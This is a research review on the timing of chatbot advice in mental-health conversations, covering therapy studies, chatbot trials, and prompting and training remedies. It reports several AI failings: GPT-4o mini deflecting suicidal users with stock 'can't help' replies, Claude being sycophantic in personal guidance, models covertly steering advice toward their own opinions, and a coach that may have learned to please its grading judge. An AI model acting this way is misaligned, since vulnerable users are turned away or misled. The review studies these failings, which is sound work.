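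Some arithmetic shows why the mistake is easy to make. Take a million messages, of which 500 contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, in line with OpenAI's estimate of 0.05%. Imagine a filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

correct flags = 0.90 × 500 = 450

false flags = 0.01 × 999,500 = 9,995

Only about one in 23 of the filter's flags is correct. A chatbot that ends the conversation at every flag would turn away 22 people who were not suicidal for each one who was. If it instead asks, "Are you having thoughts of ending your life?", the 22 lose a few seconds and the suicidal person has a chance to say yes. The filter's accuracy is invented for this example, but when signs are this rare, even a good filter produces mostly false alarms.

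GPT-4o mini often made this mistake. The judge gave middling scores to about 27% of its replies to messages expressing suicidal thoughts. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues describe a stock reply in which it apologised, said it could not provide the help the user needed and recommended a professional. They warn that such replies may discourage people from seeking help again. The models also tended to give American helplines, although the researchers were not in the United States, and seldom asked whether earlier suggestions had helped.

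A chatbot can err both by giving dangerous facts to a person at risk and by turning away someone who asks for support. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High-Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* describes a 2025 study in which ChatGPT answered high-risk questions directly 78% of the time, while popular chatbots hesitated over questions that asked for therapeutic help.

Clinicians don't agree on how much a chatbot should explore. Most of the therapists who spoke to Scholich and colleagues thought chatbots should not discuss suicidal thoughts or other high-risk subjects. On that view, a quick referral would be the right reply. *Debate*, a paper on young people and conversational AI, rejects both a refusal script and open-ended "pseudo-therapeutic" conversation. It proposes that the chatbot offer a short, structured programme outside the chat that researchers have already tested.

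A referral doesn't have to end the conversation, though. When a small separate model detects possible risk on Claude's website, a banner shows helplines for the user's country while Claude keeps replying. Anthropic also tests whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources "without being overbearing". With a helpline number already on the screen, the chatbot can ask the woman what she can't do any more. If she says she means to end her life tonight, it should stop exploring and urge her to call emergency services.

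## Does early advice or an early label harm the person who receives it?

When clinicians predict that early advice will harm people, they may partly be expressing a professional preference. *Consensus derived client outcomes and clinician actions* surveyed panels of young people, researchers and clinicians about what an online chat service should do for its clients. Among the young people, 81% rated "goals, answers and direction" as very important or essential, compared with 55% of the clinicians. Nearly all the young people and clinicians also wanted clients to feel heard and validated, so the young people weren't asking for advice instead of listening. The panels were small (43 young people and 33 clinicians in the final round), but the gap is wide enough to make clinicians' dislike of quick answers a poor guide to what clients mind.

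Clients' wishes don't show whether early advice or an early label is harmful either, because people can want things that do them no good. Studies that record what happens after advice or a diagnosis are more useful. Many of them involve human helpers, and some are decades older than ChatGPT.

### What clients do when a therapist advises

The best evidence that a therapist's manner can provoke resistance comes from *Therapist Behavior as a Determinant for Client Noncompliance* (Patterson and Forgatch, 1985). Patterson and Forgatch coded videotaped therapy sessions and found that clients were more likely to resist just after the therapist taught or confronted them, and less likely to resist after the therapist supported them or helped them to talk.

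That pattern alone could mean that therapists lecture clients who are already being difficult. In a second study, Patterson and Forgatch therefore had therapists deliberately vary how they behaved. They used an ABAB design, in which each client goes through a baseline period (A), a period when the therapist teaches and confronts (B), and then both again. If resistance rises each time the teaching and confronting start, the client's mood that day is unlikely to explain it. Resistance did increase, so the therapists caused at least some of it.

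"Teaching" is a wider category than advice, and Patterson and Forgatch report it together with confrontation, which would probably annoy people. The study also measured clients' immediate reactions, not whether they got better. In their subtitle, Patterson and Forgatch call the result "a paradox for the behavior modifier", because teaching is part of a behaviour therapist's job. Some resistance may be unavoidable even in a treatment that works.

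Resistance may still harm the client later. *Observation of client resistance* followed 27 families who had sought help managing a child's behaviour, nine of whom dropped out. How much a family resisted was related to whether it completed treatment and to how the therapist rated the outcome. But families already thinking of leaving might resist more, whatever the therapist did.

Prass and Ewell (2020), in *Solicited and Unsolicited Therapist Advice in Psychodynamic Psychotherapy*, studied advice in the sessions of 98 clients with 30 trainee therapists. Clients became less collaborative after advice they hadn't requested. Collaboration was also low after advice even when clients had asked for it. However, therapists were more likely to grant such a request when the client had been especially collaborative beforehand, so some decline would be expected even if the advice had no effect.

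A wider review, *Advice, Suggestions, Recommendations* (Hill, Knox and Duan, 2023), reported more favorable results for advice. Across seven studies with 327 clients, advice had neutral effects within the session and positive effects later, though the positive effects included clients carrying out the recommendation, which isn't the same as feeling better. The immediate effect also depended on the alliance and on how well client and therapist were collaborating before the advice came. A chatbot that gives advice in its first reply has had no time to build an alliance or start collaborating.

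### The same advice, earlier or later

None of those studies isolates timing, because a therapist who waits usually also gives different advice. Feng (2014), in *When Should Advice Be Given?*, kept the advice the same and varied when it came in a conversation. She had 572 American and 540 Chinese students each read one of 11 versions of a conversation in which a friend helps them with a failed exam or an underpaid job. The friend always gave the advice, but could also offer emotional support, ask about and analyse the problem, or do both, before or after advising.

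Students then rated the quality of the advice and how likely they were to follow it, both from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings for each position of the support or the questions.

| | Before the advice | After the advice | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support: quality of advice | 5.74 | 5.49 | 5.15 |
| Emotional support: intention to follow it | 5.31 | 4.93 | 4.81 |
| Questions and analysis: quality of advice | 5.76 | 5.15 | 5.21 |
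| Questions and analysis: intention to follow it | 5.28 | 4.96 | 4.82 |

Asking questions after the advice did not improve its perceived quality, but asking them first raised the rating by 0.61 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a medium effect. The effect on intention was about half as large. Emotional support may account for a little of these effects, because it preceded the advice in two of the four versions with questions first but in only one of the four with questions last.

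The experiment measures how people receive advice, but not whether asking questions first improves the advice, which is the main reason to ask. The friend who asked about the exam gave exactly the same advice as the friend who didn't. A real helper might have learned something and changed the suggestion, so the benefit of asking could be larger than the table shows. Feng also points out that the advice was good and that the person in the story had practically asked for it.

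However, the participants were students imagining a conversation about fairly minor problems. Feng's earlier test of the same idea, in 2009, found no benefit from asking questions first, although both experiments found a benefit from emotional support. Support also seems to matter in real conversations. In *The influence of emotional support quality on advice evaluation*, 228 people discussed a real problem with a friend, and those whose friend comforted them more skilfully rated the advice more highly.

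General-purpose chatbots tend to sympathise before they advise, which is the half of Feng's sequence with the firmer evidence. They leave out the other half, on which her two experiments gave conflicting results.

### Whether resistance leads to worse outcomes

According to the theory behind motivational interviewing, clients who are advised too soon may argue against change, and those who do then change less. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) tested each step with data from 36 studies and 3,025 participants, covering drinking, drug use and other habits.

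In motivational interviewing, a client's arguments against change are called "sustain talk". Therapists who did more of what the method discourages heard more sustain talk (a correlation of 0.16). *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* describes the discouraged practices as advising, confronting and being directive. Clients who produced more sustain talk had worse outcomes (0.19). Both correlations are in the direction that motivational interviewing theory predicts, and neither is plausibly due to chance.

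They are weak, though, and become very weak when put together. If the therapist's style affected the outcome only by way of sustain talk, the correlation between style and outcome would be the product of the two:

0.16 × 0.19 ≈ 0.03

A correlation of 0.03 accounts for about 0.1% of the variation between clients. The calculation covers only the theory's proposed mechanism, so advice could still harm clients in some other way.

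The theory doesn't easily explain why the recommended skills, such as open questions and reflections, were more strongly correlated with sustain talk (0.40) than the discouraged ones were. They were also correlated with talk in favour of change (0.55). Perhaps longer sessions contain more of these skills and more of both kinds of talk, or good questions bring out both sides of a client's ambivalence. Magill and colleagues avoided this problem by using proportions instead of counts. Therapists who kept more closely to the method heard a slightly higher share of talk in favour of change (0.11), and clients with a higher share did slightly better (0.16).

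None of these correlations shows what caused what. A client who keeps explaining why he can't stop drinking may frustrate a counsellor into giving advice, and he may also be the least ready to stop.

Reviews of other kinds of therapy have the same problem. *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome* (Kadur, Lüdemann and Andreas, 2020) covers ten studies with only 121 patients in total. Supportive and exploratory statements were generally associated with improvement, and controlling or challenging ones with the opposite. But in the largest study, which had 40 patients, directive and partly educational elements were also associated with improvement. In another study, therapists were more supportive in sessions where the alliance was poor, presumably because they were trying to repair it, so that correlation is not good evidence that support damages the alliance.

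Clients who resist being told what to do tend to do better in less directive therapies, while more compliant clients do well with direction. An average across all clients could therefore hide harm to those who resist direction.

### What a diagnostic label does

An early label can do good. The person who receives it may learn that their problem has a name, that other people have it and that treatments exist. But they may also come to believe that the problem is part of who they are.

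Altmann, Fleischer and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health*, found that labels had mixed effects. In two experiments, with 261 and 684 participants, people read about someone whose problems were on the borderline of a disorder. When the description included a diagnostic label, readers thought the person was more in need of professional treatment. There was some evidence that they also felt more empathy and were more willing to make allowances at work, school or home. But the label could also make readers think the person had less control over the problem and was less likely to recover.

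These readers were judging somebody else, whereas *Impact of alternative terminology for depression on help‐seeking intention* tested something closer to a label for oneself. The researchers randomly assigned 676 people to read an account of the same problem with no label or with one of three labels, including depression and burnout, and asked what they would think and do. The "depression" label raised perceived severity from 5.06 to 5.54 out of 7 but had no clear effect on worry, self-stigma or the intention to seek help. The sense of personal control, a possible concern given Altmann's results, barely differed (5.72 out of 10 without a label and 5.54 with "depression").

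The referral affected participants' intention to seek help more than the label did. Participants whose account recommended a clinical psychologist scored 3.77 out of 5 on this measure, against 3.34 for those referred to a "mind coach". The "depression" label changed the score by only 0.11, which could easily be chance. If this carries over to chatbots, a user loses little motivation to get help when the chatbot says "please see a psychologist about this" without guessing at a diagnosis.

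A label may also lead people who don't need help to seek it. *Testing the diagnostic expansion hypothesis with a population-based survey* asked Australians about a series of situations and noted who described them as depression. For a person who was currently well but had a family history of depression, respondents who used the label scored 1.38 points higher on intention to seek professional help than those who didn't (the average score was 12). The difference was 0.35 for major depression, which could be chance, and zero for major depression with suicidal thoughts. People seem to recognise that a severely depressed person needs help whether or not they use the word. But respondents chose the label themselves, so those who use it more broadly may also trust doctors more, which could explain the difference.

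These studies use imagined cases and capture only a single moment, so they can't show whether relief might fade or a gloomy view of oneself might set in during the months after a label. They also assume that the label comes from a credible source, whereas chatbots often name a disorder on far too little information.

A wrong label does the most concrete harm when it leads to the wrong treatment. A chatbot can't prescribe, so a man who wakes at four and once had a week of feeling marvellous would get the wrong prescription only if a doctor accepted "depression" without asking about his past. He seems more likely to stop looking for what is wrong. Once he thinks he knows, he has less reason to mention that he eats lunch alone. This is a guess, and nobody appears to have measured how often it happens.

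### ChatGPT against nothing

Research on language models in mental health has mostly examined the models' replies rather than their effects on users. *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, a systematic review, found that only four of 55 papers assessed effects on treatment or on people's symptoms and emotions, and that two of those four included patients with a diagnosis.

The trial closest to the question is *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 147 adults to three groups for three weeks. Sixty talked to ordinary ChatGPT three times a week about whatever was bothering them. Another 44 used ChatMind, an app built on solution-focused therapy, which concentrates on what the client wants and the next small step towards it. The other 43 got nothing until the trial was over.

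The table shows each chatbot's effect compared with no intervention, in standard deviations, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets. For depression and anxiety, a negative number means people improved more.

| | ChatGPT | ChatMind |
|---|---|---|
| Depression symptoms (PHQ-9) | −0.44 (−0.82 to −0.06) | −0.47 (−0.84 to −0.11) |
| Severity of depression and its effect on daily life | −0.12 (−0.50 to 0.26) | −0.25 (−0.66 to 0.15) |
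| Anxiety | −0.27 (−0.70 to 0.16) | −0.37 (−0.83 to 0.08) |
| Well-being | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.56) | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.51) |

On the PHQ-9, a questionnaire covering nine symptoms of depression and scored from 0 to 27, ChatGPT users improved by 2.5 points more than people who got nothing. That is less than the roughly 3.3 points researchers usually require before calling a change noticeable to the patient, but it is still evidence that general-purpose chatbots don't generally make people worse.

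This evidence is weak. Between a third and a half of the participants dropped out, depending on which of the paper's counts one uses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who received no intervention may have been disappointed. The comparison between ChatGPT and no intervention wasn't part of the original plan, and Kuta and colleagues didn't correct it for the number of tests they ran. They recruited partly through another app from ChatMind's parent company, so the participants probably already liked this kind of product.

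ChatMind starts each session by finding out what the problem is and what the user expects, and only then moves on to a solution. ChatGPT had no instructions to do this. If asking first greatly improved symptoms, ChatMind should have done better, but the two differed by only 0.03 standard deviations on the PHQ-9. However, the confidence interval runs from −0.46 to 0.39, so either could still have a useful advantage. The products also differed in many other ways, and nobody checked how early each one gave advice.

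### People follow the advice and feel about the same

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger trial at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Some of a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Three-quarters of these people later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the follow-up came after two weeks, and the figure was 60% even for severe, high-stakes personal issues.

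People who received advice from the model showed no lasting gain in well-being over people who had merely chatted with it. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who expects early advice to be harmful, since thousands of pieces of advice from a model that had little information about them didn't visibly lower their average well-being. But most of them followed the advice, so we can't count on users to ignore a chatbot that gets them wrong. They may not follow it blindly, though. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice from an AI that justified it badly.

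A month of emotional conversations with an AI may do slight harm. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people who discussed emotional issues with an AI ended the month with worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. The study didn't separate conversations by how much advice the AI gave, and going over one's troubles for a month might lower anyone's mood a bit.

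People usually feel better right after talking to a chatbot. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) compared chatbot conversations with writing in a journal and found higher momentary well-being after the conversations, particularly when people talked about something negative. It is unclear whether this improvement lasts. The British trial shows that people can enjoy a conversation without it changing their lives.

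### Chatbots made for therapy

Products designed as treatments have produced more impressive results. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth, on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half used it and the rest joined a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms improved significantly and that users said they could trust Therabot about as much as a human professional.

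A waiting list is a weak comparison, and results vary when chatbots are compared with more active alternatives. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, gave 540 adults either an app from the company Limbic, where several of the researchers work, or the same kind of therapy in PDF workbooks. People used the app far more, but symptoms improved by a similar amount in both groups. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a trial in which university students who used a conversational AI platform for 12 weeks had lower anxiety than those in face-to-face group therapy.

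Pooled results are mixed too. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* found a reduction in depression of 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies, close to Kuta's figure for plain ChatGPT, and practically no effect on anxiety across eight. The depression results varied considerably between studies, so the average may apply to few actual products.

*A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) compared general-purpose models with a therapy product in a trial of 227 people. Each person had a live session with a plain model such as GPT-4 or Claude, the same model controlled by Limbic's clinical software, or a licensed cognitive behavioural therapist. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing which was which. On a standard scale of therapist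 competence, the models with Limbic's software scored 43% higher than the plain models, and also scored higher than the human therapists.

These ratings measure clinicians' opinions of a session, but they don't show whether the client got better. Limbic does report recovery rates from its app. Of the people with the most exposure to the clinical software, 52% recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. Nobody assigned people to high or low exposure, so the software may not explain the difference. People who complete structured exercises week after week are probably more motivated, and some users were also having therapy with a human at the time.

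None of this can excuse or convict early advice, because no trial here took one chatbot and varied only when it advised.

### Harms that a small trial would miss

Kuta and colleagues report no safety incidents. They excluded people in psychiatric treatment and relied on ChatGPT's own safeguards in the ChatGPT group. Their questionnaires measured depression, anxiety and well-being, and would not have shown whether someone felt dismissed or wrongly believed they had a disorder.

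Even for serious harm, an empty record from a small group says little. If a harm strikes a share p of users, the chance of seeing no case among 60 people is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 60 times. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest rate that the trial could reasonably have missed:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.049

The researchers could therefore have missed a harm that affected one ChatGPT user in 21, even if they would have heard about it from people who dropped out. Ruling out a harm that affects one user in 1,000 would take about 3,000 participants. More than a billion people use AI, so even a harm that rare could affect a great many people.

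Personal accounts can show how a rare harm might happen, but not how often it does. Prospect's *Why I should never have used ChatGPT as an OCD therapist* (2025) describes one such case. Its writer has obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people have intrusive thoughts and feel driven to do things that relieve the anxiety. The writer's therapist had retired, and after a panic attack the writer turned to ChatGPT, found it warm and calming, and was soon going back repeatedly.

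One evening the writer asked ChatGPT, "Why am I struggling with low mood?" It replied kindly and asked whether the writer would like to talk about the last week or two. This was a good open question, the kind therapists complain chatbots don't ask, and it led to an hour of conversation. But it was wrong for this writer, because seeking reassurance online was one of their compulsions, and the long talks fed the rumination the writer needed to stop. Later, ChatGPT repeatedly advised a drastic life choice the writer didn't want to make, which the writer said "sent me into a meltdown". The writer then gave up the chatbot and emailed a new therapist.

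The advice fits the usual complaint that chatbots advise too early, but the problem with the hour of talking was too much exploration. A therapist who knew about the disorder would probably have cut the conversation short, and no fixed rule about how many questions to ask before advising would have made ChatGPT do that. The article doesn't reproduce the conversations, so readers can't check how much information the chatbot had or how it replied. The writer was also getting worse before using ChatGPT.

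Akbulut and colleagues saw a milder problem when they piloted their study of relationship advice on 119 people. The model escalated the emotional content of some conversations, so they rewrote its instructions before the main trial.

### What can be carried over from human therapy

The demonstrated harm is modest. A therapist who teaches and confronts can make a client resist in the moment, and people rate advice lower when the questions come after it. Both findings come from experiments, so the direction of cause is fairly clear, but the outcomes are limited to momentary resistance and ratings of advice.

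Applying evidence about therapists to chatbots requires an inference. People may resist a therapist partly to save face, which matters less with a program, and a program is also easier to ignore or leave. Early advice might therefore do less harm when it comes from a chatbot than when it comes from a person. But these differences might equally make the harm harder to detect, because a client who feels misunderstood often shows it, while a user who leaves is missing from the data.

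No study has tested whether early chatbot advice worsens symptoms, puts people off therapy or teaches them to distrust their own judgement. The effects of an unfounded label from a chatbot are also untested. Nobody has shown that early advice is safe for seriously ill people either, and most trials exclude them.

### Compared with no care

Many chatbot users have no therapist, so for them the alternative to a chatbot is often no treatment rather than good therapy. Figures collected by Kuta and colleagues show that fewer than half of adults with a mental illness get any treatment, even in rich countries. Of people with depression, 23% receive minimally adequate treatment in high-income countries and 8% in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Waiting times average more than three months.

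For someone on such a list, the relevant comparison is with the group in Kuta's trial that got nothing, whose depression scores rose by about 0.6 points over the three weeks while the ChatGPT group's fell by about 1.8. If those figures hold up, a person with mild symptoms and nobody to talk to is probably better off with a chatbot that advises too soon than with no conversation. However, the participants were not seeking treatment, and the result is not evidence about people who have psychosis or are planning suicide.

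The alternative to a chatbot is also sometimes another form of help rather than no care. The writer in Prospect had no therapist at the time of the panic attack but found one to email as soon as they stopped using the chatbot, so the chatbot may have delayed their search by several weeks. Akbulut and colleagues found that taking advice from an AI can change how willing people say they are to seek advice from other people. A person who can't get an appointment could still talk to a friend or work through a self-help book. In McFadyen's trial, the people with the PDF workbooks improved about as much as the people with the app.

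## Can prompts or further training correct the timing?

The cheapest remedy is an instruction. A company can put one in the system prompt, and a user can type one at the start of a chat:

> Before you suggest anything, find out what is going on. Ask me one short question at a time, and tell me what you have understood so far. Don't name a disorder. When you think you know enough, ask whether I want advice. If I might be in danger, ignore these rules and tell me how to get help.

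Nobody has tested this exact wording, but it resembles instructions that researchers use. The prompt in *GEMCo* (2026), a project on German email counselling, tells the model to "clarify and explore first" and to offer concrete steps only once the exchange is ready for them. *PSY-STEP* (2026) divides counselling into stages, and its instructions for the first stage rule out advice and call for reflection and gentle open questions instead.

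### Asking the model to explore first

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026), a study of how models revise their beliefs during a conversation, needed such an instruction for its experiment to work. A simulated user described a quarrel to an adviser model, one fact at a time, to find out whether the user had been in the wrong. Without the instruction, the adviser began drafting solutions in formatted lists, its usual style, and the simulated user copied the format.

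The researchers therefore prompted the adviser to act like a therapist by asking questions, reflecting back what the user said and pointing out what the user might be missing. The prompt also included the instruction "don't offer solutions or draft messages for them". The advisers then hardly ever gave a verdict either, even though users can reasonably ask whether they were wrong. On posts where Reddit readers had judged the poster to be at fault, most of the seven models stated a verdict in 1% of replies or fewer, and none did so in more than 11%.

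The same prompt instructed the models not to simply agree with the user, but they echoed the user's framing in 41% to 99% of replies, depending on the model and the user's manner. These were older open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, and newer models may follow such instructions better.

A more elaborate approach is to build a system around the model. *PsyProbe* (2026) keeps a running record of the user's state, identifies what is still unknown and asks about it. It beat simpler systems in automatic evaluations. This design addresses the weakness Huang and colleagues found, that models misjudge how much information they lack. Baldo and colleagues did something similar by offering the model its therapeutic moves as tools.

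The clearest evidence that prompts have limits comes from Long and colleagues, who compared their health-coaching chatbot with GPT-5.5 under two prompts. The first was the coach's own prompt, and the second added the full marking scheme, which lists faults such as premature planning and unsolicited advice. Faults appeared in 11.6% of GPT-5.5's sentences with the first prompt and 12.5% with the second. Adding the marking scheme raised its average quality score from 3.73 to 3.99 out of 5 but didn't reduce the faults. With a client who resisted generic advice, more than a quarter of GPT-5.5's sentences were faulty under either prompt.

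### Training a counsellor not to push

*Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) tests what happens when developers train a model against a single fault. It looks at moments when a client argues against changing, such as when a student says that drinking is normal at university. In motivational interviewing, the counsellor should "roll with resistance", which means accepting the client's view without arguing while keeping the subject open. A counsellor can fail by pushing (arguing, warning, or giving advice without permission) or by giving in (agreeing that nothing needs to change).

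The researchers took 452 such moments from transcripts and had three small open models write the counsellor's next reply. An LLM judge scored the replies from 0 to 3 on two scales. Goal persistence is how well a reply keeps the focus on the change the client came to discuss. Attunement is how well it reflects the client's position and respects the client's right to decide.

The models pushed far more often than they gave in. Llama 3.1 8B pushed in 24% of its replies, Qwen3 8B in 35% and Qwen2.5 7B in 60%, while none gave in more than 8.5% of the time. "Pushing" is a slightly harsh label, though, because it includes replies that stayed on the subject but offered only generic sympathy.

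Chen and colleagues then trained the models with direct preference optimisation. Each training example paired a good reply with a bad one, and the versions differed mainly in which fault the bad replies showed. A different judge compared each trained model with the original on 142 new moments, choosing which reply better maintained the goal and which better respected the client's autonomy. The table shows how often each version of Qwen3 8B won. Ties count as half a win, so 50% means the version did no better or worse than the original.

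| What the researchers did | Wins on goal persistence (%) | Wins on attunement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Added one sentence to the prompt | 45 | 81 |
| Trained it to imitate good replies | 35 | 52 |
| Trained it against giving in | 52 | 53 |
| Trained it against both faults | 42 | 58 |
| Trained it against pushing | 40 | 61 |

Training against pushing made this model more respectful but less persistent. All three models became less persistent, winning only 38% to 40% of the comparisons on that measure. Two became more attuned, but Qwen2.5, which had pushed the most, did not. Training against giving in had little effect, presumably because the models rarely gave in to begin with.

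In one example, a client said they drank five or six beers, but spread over the whole evening. The original model replied that this could still be binge drinking and asked how the client felt about that. The trained model replied that this was a good point and that how the client drank mattered more than the total. The same training improved the reply to the student. The original model had asked whether the student had thought about health, relationships and schoolwork, while the trained model accepted that the student wasn't concerned and said it was good that they were talking about it.

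The extra sentence in the prompt told the model to reflect the client's view, respect their right to decide and avoid arguing, but not to drop the subject of change. It improved attunement more than any of the training did, and its effect on persistence could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training causes the loss of persistence, and that a model can become more attuned without becoming less persistent.

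These results support the conclusion only weakly. The prompt's 45% has a margin of error of about eight points, so the true figure could be as low as the 40% for training against pushing. The researchers also tried the prompt on only one model. The version trained only to imitate good replies, with no penalty for pushing, lost the most persistence, so something in the example replies may be partly responsible for the loss.

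The effects were also modest. On the 0-to-3 scale, Qwen3's persistence score stayed at about 2.92 after it was trained not to push, and its attunement score rose from 2.25 to 2.39. The judge detected the loss of persistence only when comparing two replies side by side.

Less persistence may not even make a counsellor worse. Three coders with counselling training barely agreed about persistence (kappa averaged 0.13), and human therapists in poor sessions scored slightly higher on it than those in good ones. Replies were also assessed one at a time, but a counsellor may concede a point in order to return to it later. These clients had come to discuss a particular change, whereas someone who types "I've had a bad week" has given the chatbot no goal to pursue.

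### Training on whole conversations

Long and colleagues judged each reply partly by what came after it. At some point in a practice conversation, the coach wrote three possible replies, the simulated client answered each in three ways, and so on for four steps, which produced 81 possible continuations. They then calculated the value of each reply:

value = judge's score for the reply + γ × average value of what follows

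The constant γ is at most 1, and a smaller γ makes later results count for less. Suppose a list of sleep tips and the question "What are the nights like?" both score 3 on their own, but the exchanges that follow are worth 3 on average after the tips and 4.5 after the question. With γ at 0.9, the tips are worth 5.7 and the question 7.05, so training would favour the question.

The judge scored how well the coach drew out reasons for change, how well it handled arguments against change, and how empathetic it was. The researchers used a pair of replies for training only if the better one scored at least as high as the other on all three, so the coach couldn't gain empathy by getting worse at the rest. They also trained the simulated client to say whatever made the coach perform badly, so the practice became harder as the coach improved. On the hardest test client, a coach that had practised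 with an unchanging client stalled at about 3.1 out of 5, while one that had practised with the adapting client reached 4.25.

The finished coach committed faults in only 0.33% of its sentences, about a thirty-fifth of GPT-5.5's rate, although it was built on a much older model. But the same judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored both the training and the test, so the coach may have learned to produce replies that this judge scores well. A human practitioner who ranked pairs of replies without knowing the judge's choices did largely agree with them. The bigger problem for assessing timing is that the test scored only the coach's fourth to eighth replies and left out the first three, where advice is most likely to be premature.

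Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, tested their model on people who were not patients. The team, largely from Google, trained a small Gemini model to conduct psychiatric intake, the first interview, in which a clinician takes a history and works out what might be wrong. The model practised on a pool of 48,243 invented patients, who held back important facts until it gained their trust or asked the right question. A larger Gemini model scored its diagnosis, communication and safety together. The researchers reasoned that a model rewarded only for diagnosis could end up interrogating patients, while one rewarded only for empathy could comfort them without ever finding out what was wrong.

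For the main test, 32 psychiatrists played the patients in 60 scenarios. In each scenario, the same psychiatrist talked to both the trained and untrained models without being told which was which. Another 15 psychiatrists graded the transcripts and gave the trained model the higher grade in 46 of the 60 (76.7%). The first three rows of the table come from these interviews and the last two from simulations.

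| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of messages from the model | 8 | 60 |
| Appropriate list of possible diagnoses (%) | 33.3 | 68.3 |
| Comprehensive and appropriate treatment advice (%) | 26.7 | 46.7 |
| Left out at least one critical question (%) | 96.9 | 60.6 |
| Underrated the urgency of care in deliberately difficult cases (%) | 30.5 | 12.9 |

Both models had the same detailed prompt, with instructions to take a structured history, build rapport and screen for danger. The untrained model still finished after a median of eight messages, which is further evidence that good instructions don't always prevent a model from ending its questions too soon.

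The psychiatrists who played the patients rated the trained model as more empathic (3.39 against 2.89 out of 5), despite its long questioning. But a real patient in distress might not stay for 60 exchanges, which would take an hour at a minute each. Many of the extra questions may also have been unnecessary, since the scenarios with the most extra messages did not show reliably larger gains.

Schmidgall and colleagues compared the trained model only with its untrained version, not with clinicians or larger models, and they say it isn't ready to assess patients on its own. Training improved the model by 2.11 standard deviations with simulated patients and an LLM judge, but by only 0.71 when psychiatrists filled both roles. This gap is a reason to discount results that come only from simulation, and the health coach's improvement might shrink in the same way with real clients.

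### What the companies have changed

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) announced a change that comes close to a rule about timing. When a user asks whether to end a relationship, ChatGPT is meant to help the user think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, rather than give its own verdict. More than 90 physicians helped OpenAI write criteria for judging long conversations, but the announcement gives no figures on whether ChatGPT now behaves this way.

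An outside test of GPT-5, the model OpenAI released that month, was discouraging. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT-5 hasn’t fully fixed its most concerning problem* describes work by Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face. Her team explicitly told GPT-5 that they felt overwhelmed and needed it to listen, but it replied with 710 words of advice. One reply doesn't show how often this happened, and OpenAI has released several newer models since.

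The clinicians who helped with OpenAI's October 2025 update wrote ideal replies and rated the model's. The update covered emotional reliance on AI as well as crises, and on emotional reliance the clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies than from GPT-4o. OpenAI did not report how soon the updated model gives advice. One of the improved replies it published is to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model says that this can't happen, gives a five-step calming exercise, suggests people to talk to, and only then asks what feels most frightening. That order may be right for someone begging for help after a long conversation, but it shows that clinical input doesn't necessarily produce a model that asks questions before giving advice.

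Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and used a classifier to find those in which people wanted guidance about their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). With new training data, the rate for relationship guidance halved between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The classifier checked whether Claude pushed back and spoke frankly, but a model can do either too early, for example by answering "Yes, leave him" in its first reply, before it knows anything about the relationship.

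Google's nearest equivalent is the intake study, which describes a research prototype and not a change to the Gemini app.

A chatbot that helps people think can still influence what they decide. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) compares models' stated opinions on a question with the advice they give to someone facing it, and reports that the models covertly steer their advice towards those opinions. A chatbot can also give advice through its questions, for example by asking "What would you lose by staying?" but never "What would you lose by leaving?"

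### The cost of waiting

Penalising a model for advising too soon is easy, but the penalty alone doesn't teach it when it knows enough to advise. A model can avoid the penalty by asking a useful question, but it can also ask a pointless one, agree with the client or decline to answer. This is probably why the remedies overcorrect in such different ways. The cautious prompt in Safe-Psych, for instance, led some models to withhold diagnoses that the hospital notes supported.

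Waiting also has a cost that simulations tend to miss, because simulated clients rarely leave. Suppose that each question makes 2% of the remaining users give up:

after 8 questions: 0.98^8 ≈ 85% remain

after 60 questions: 0.98^60 ≈ 30% remain

The 2% figure is invented, but if it were right, the longer interview would have to be nearly three times as useful to those who finished it to match the overall benefit of the shorter one. It might be that much more useful for a psychiatric intake, but probably not for advice about a noisy neighbour.

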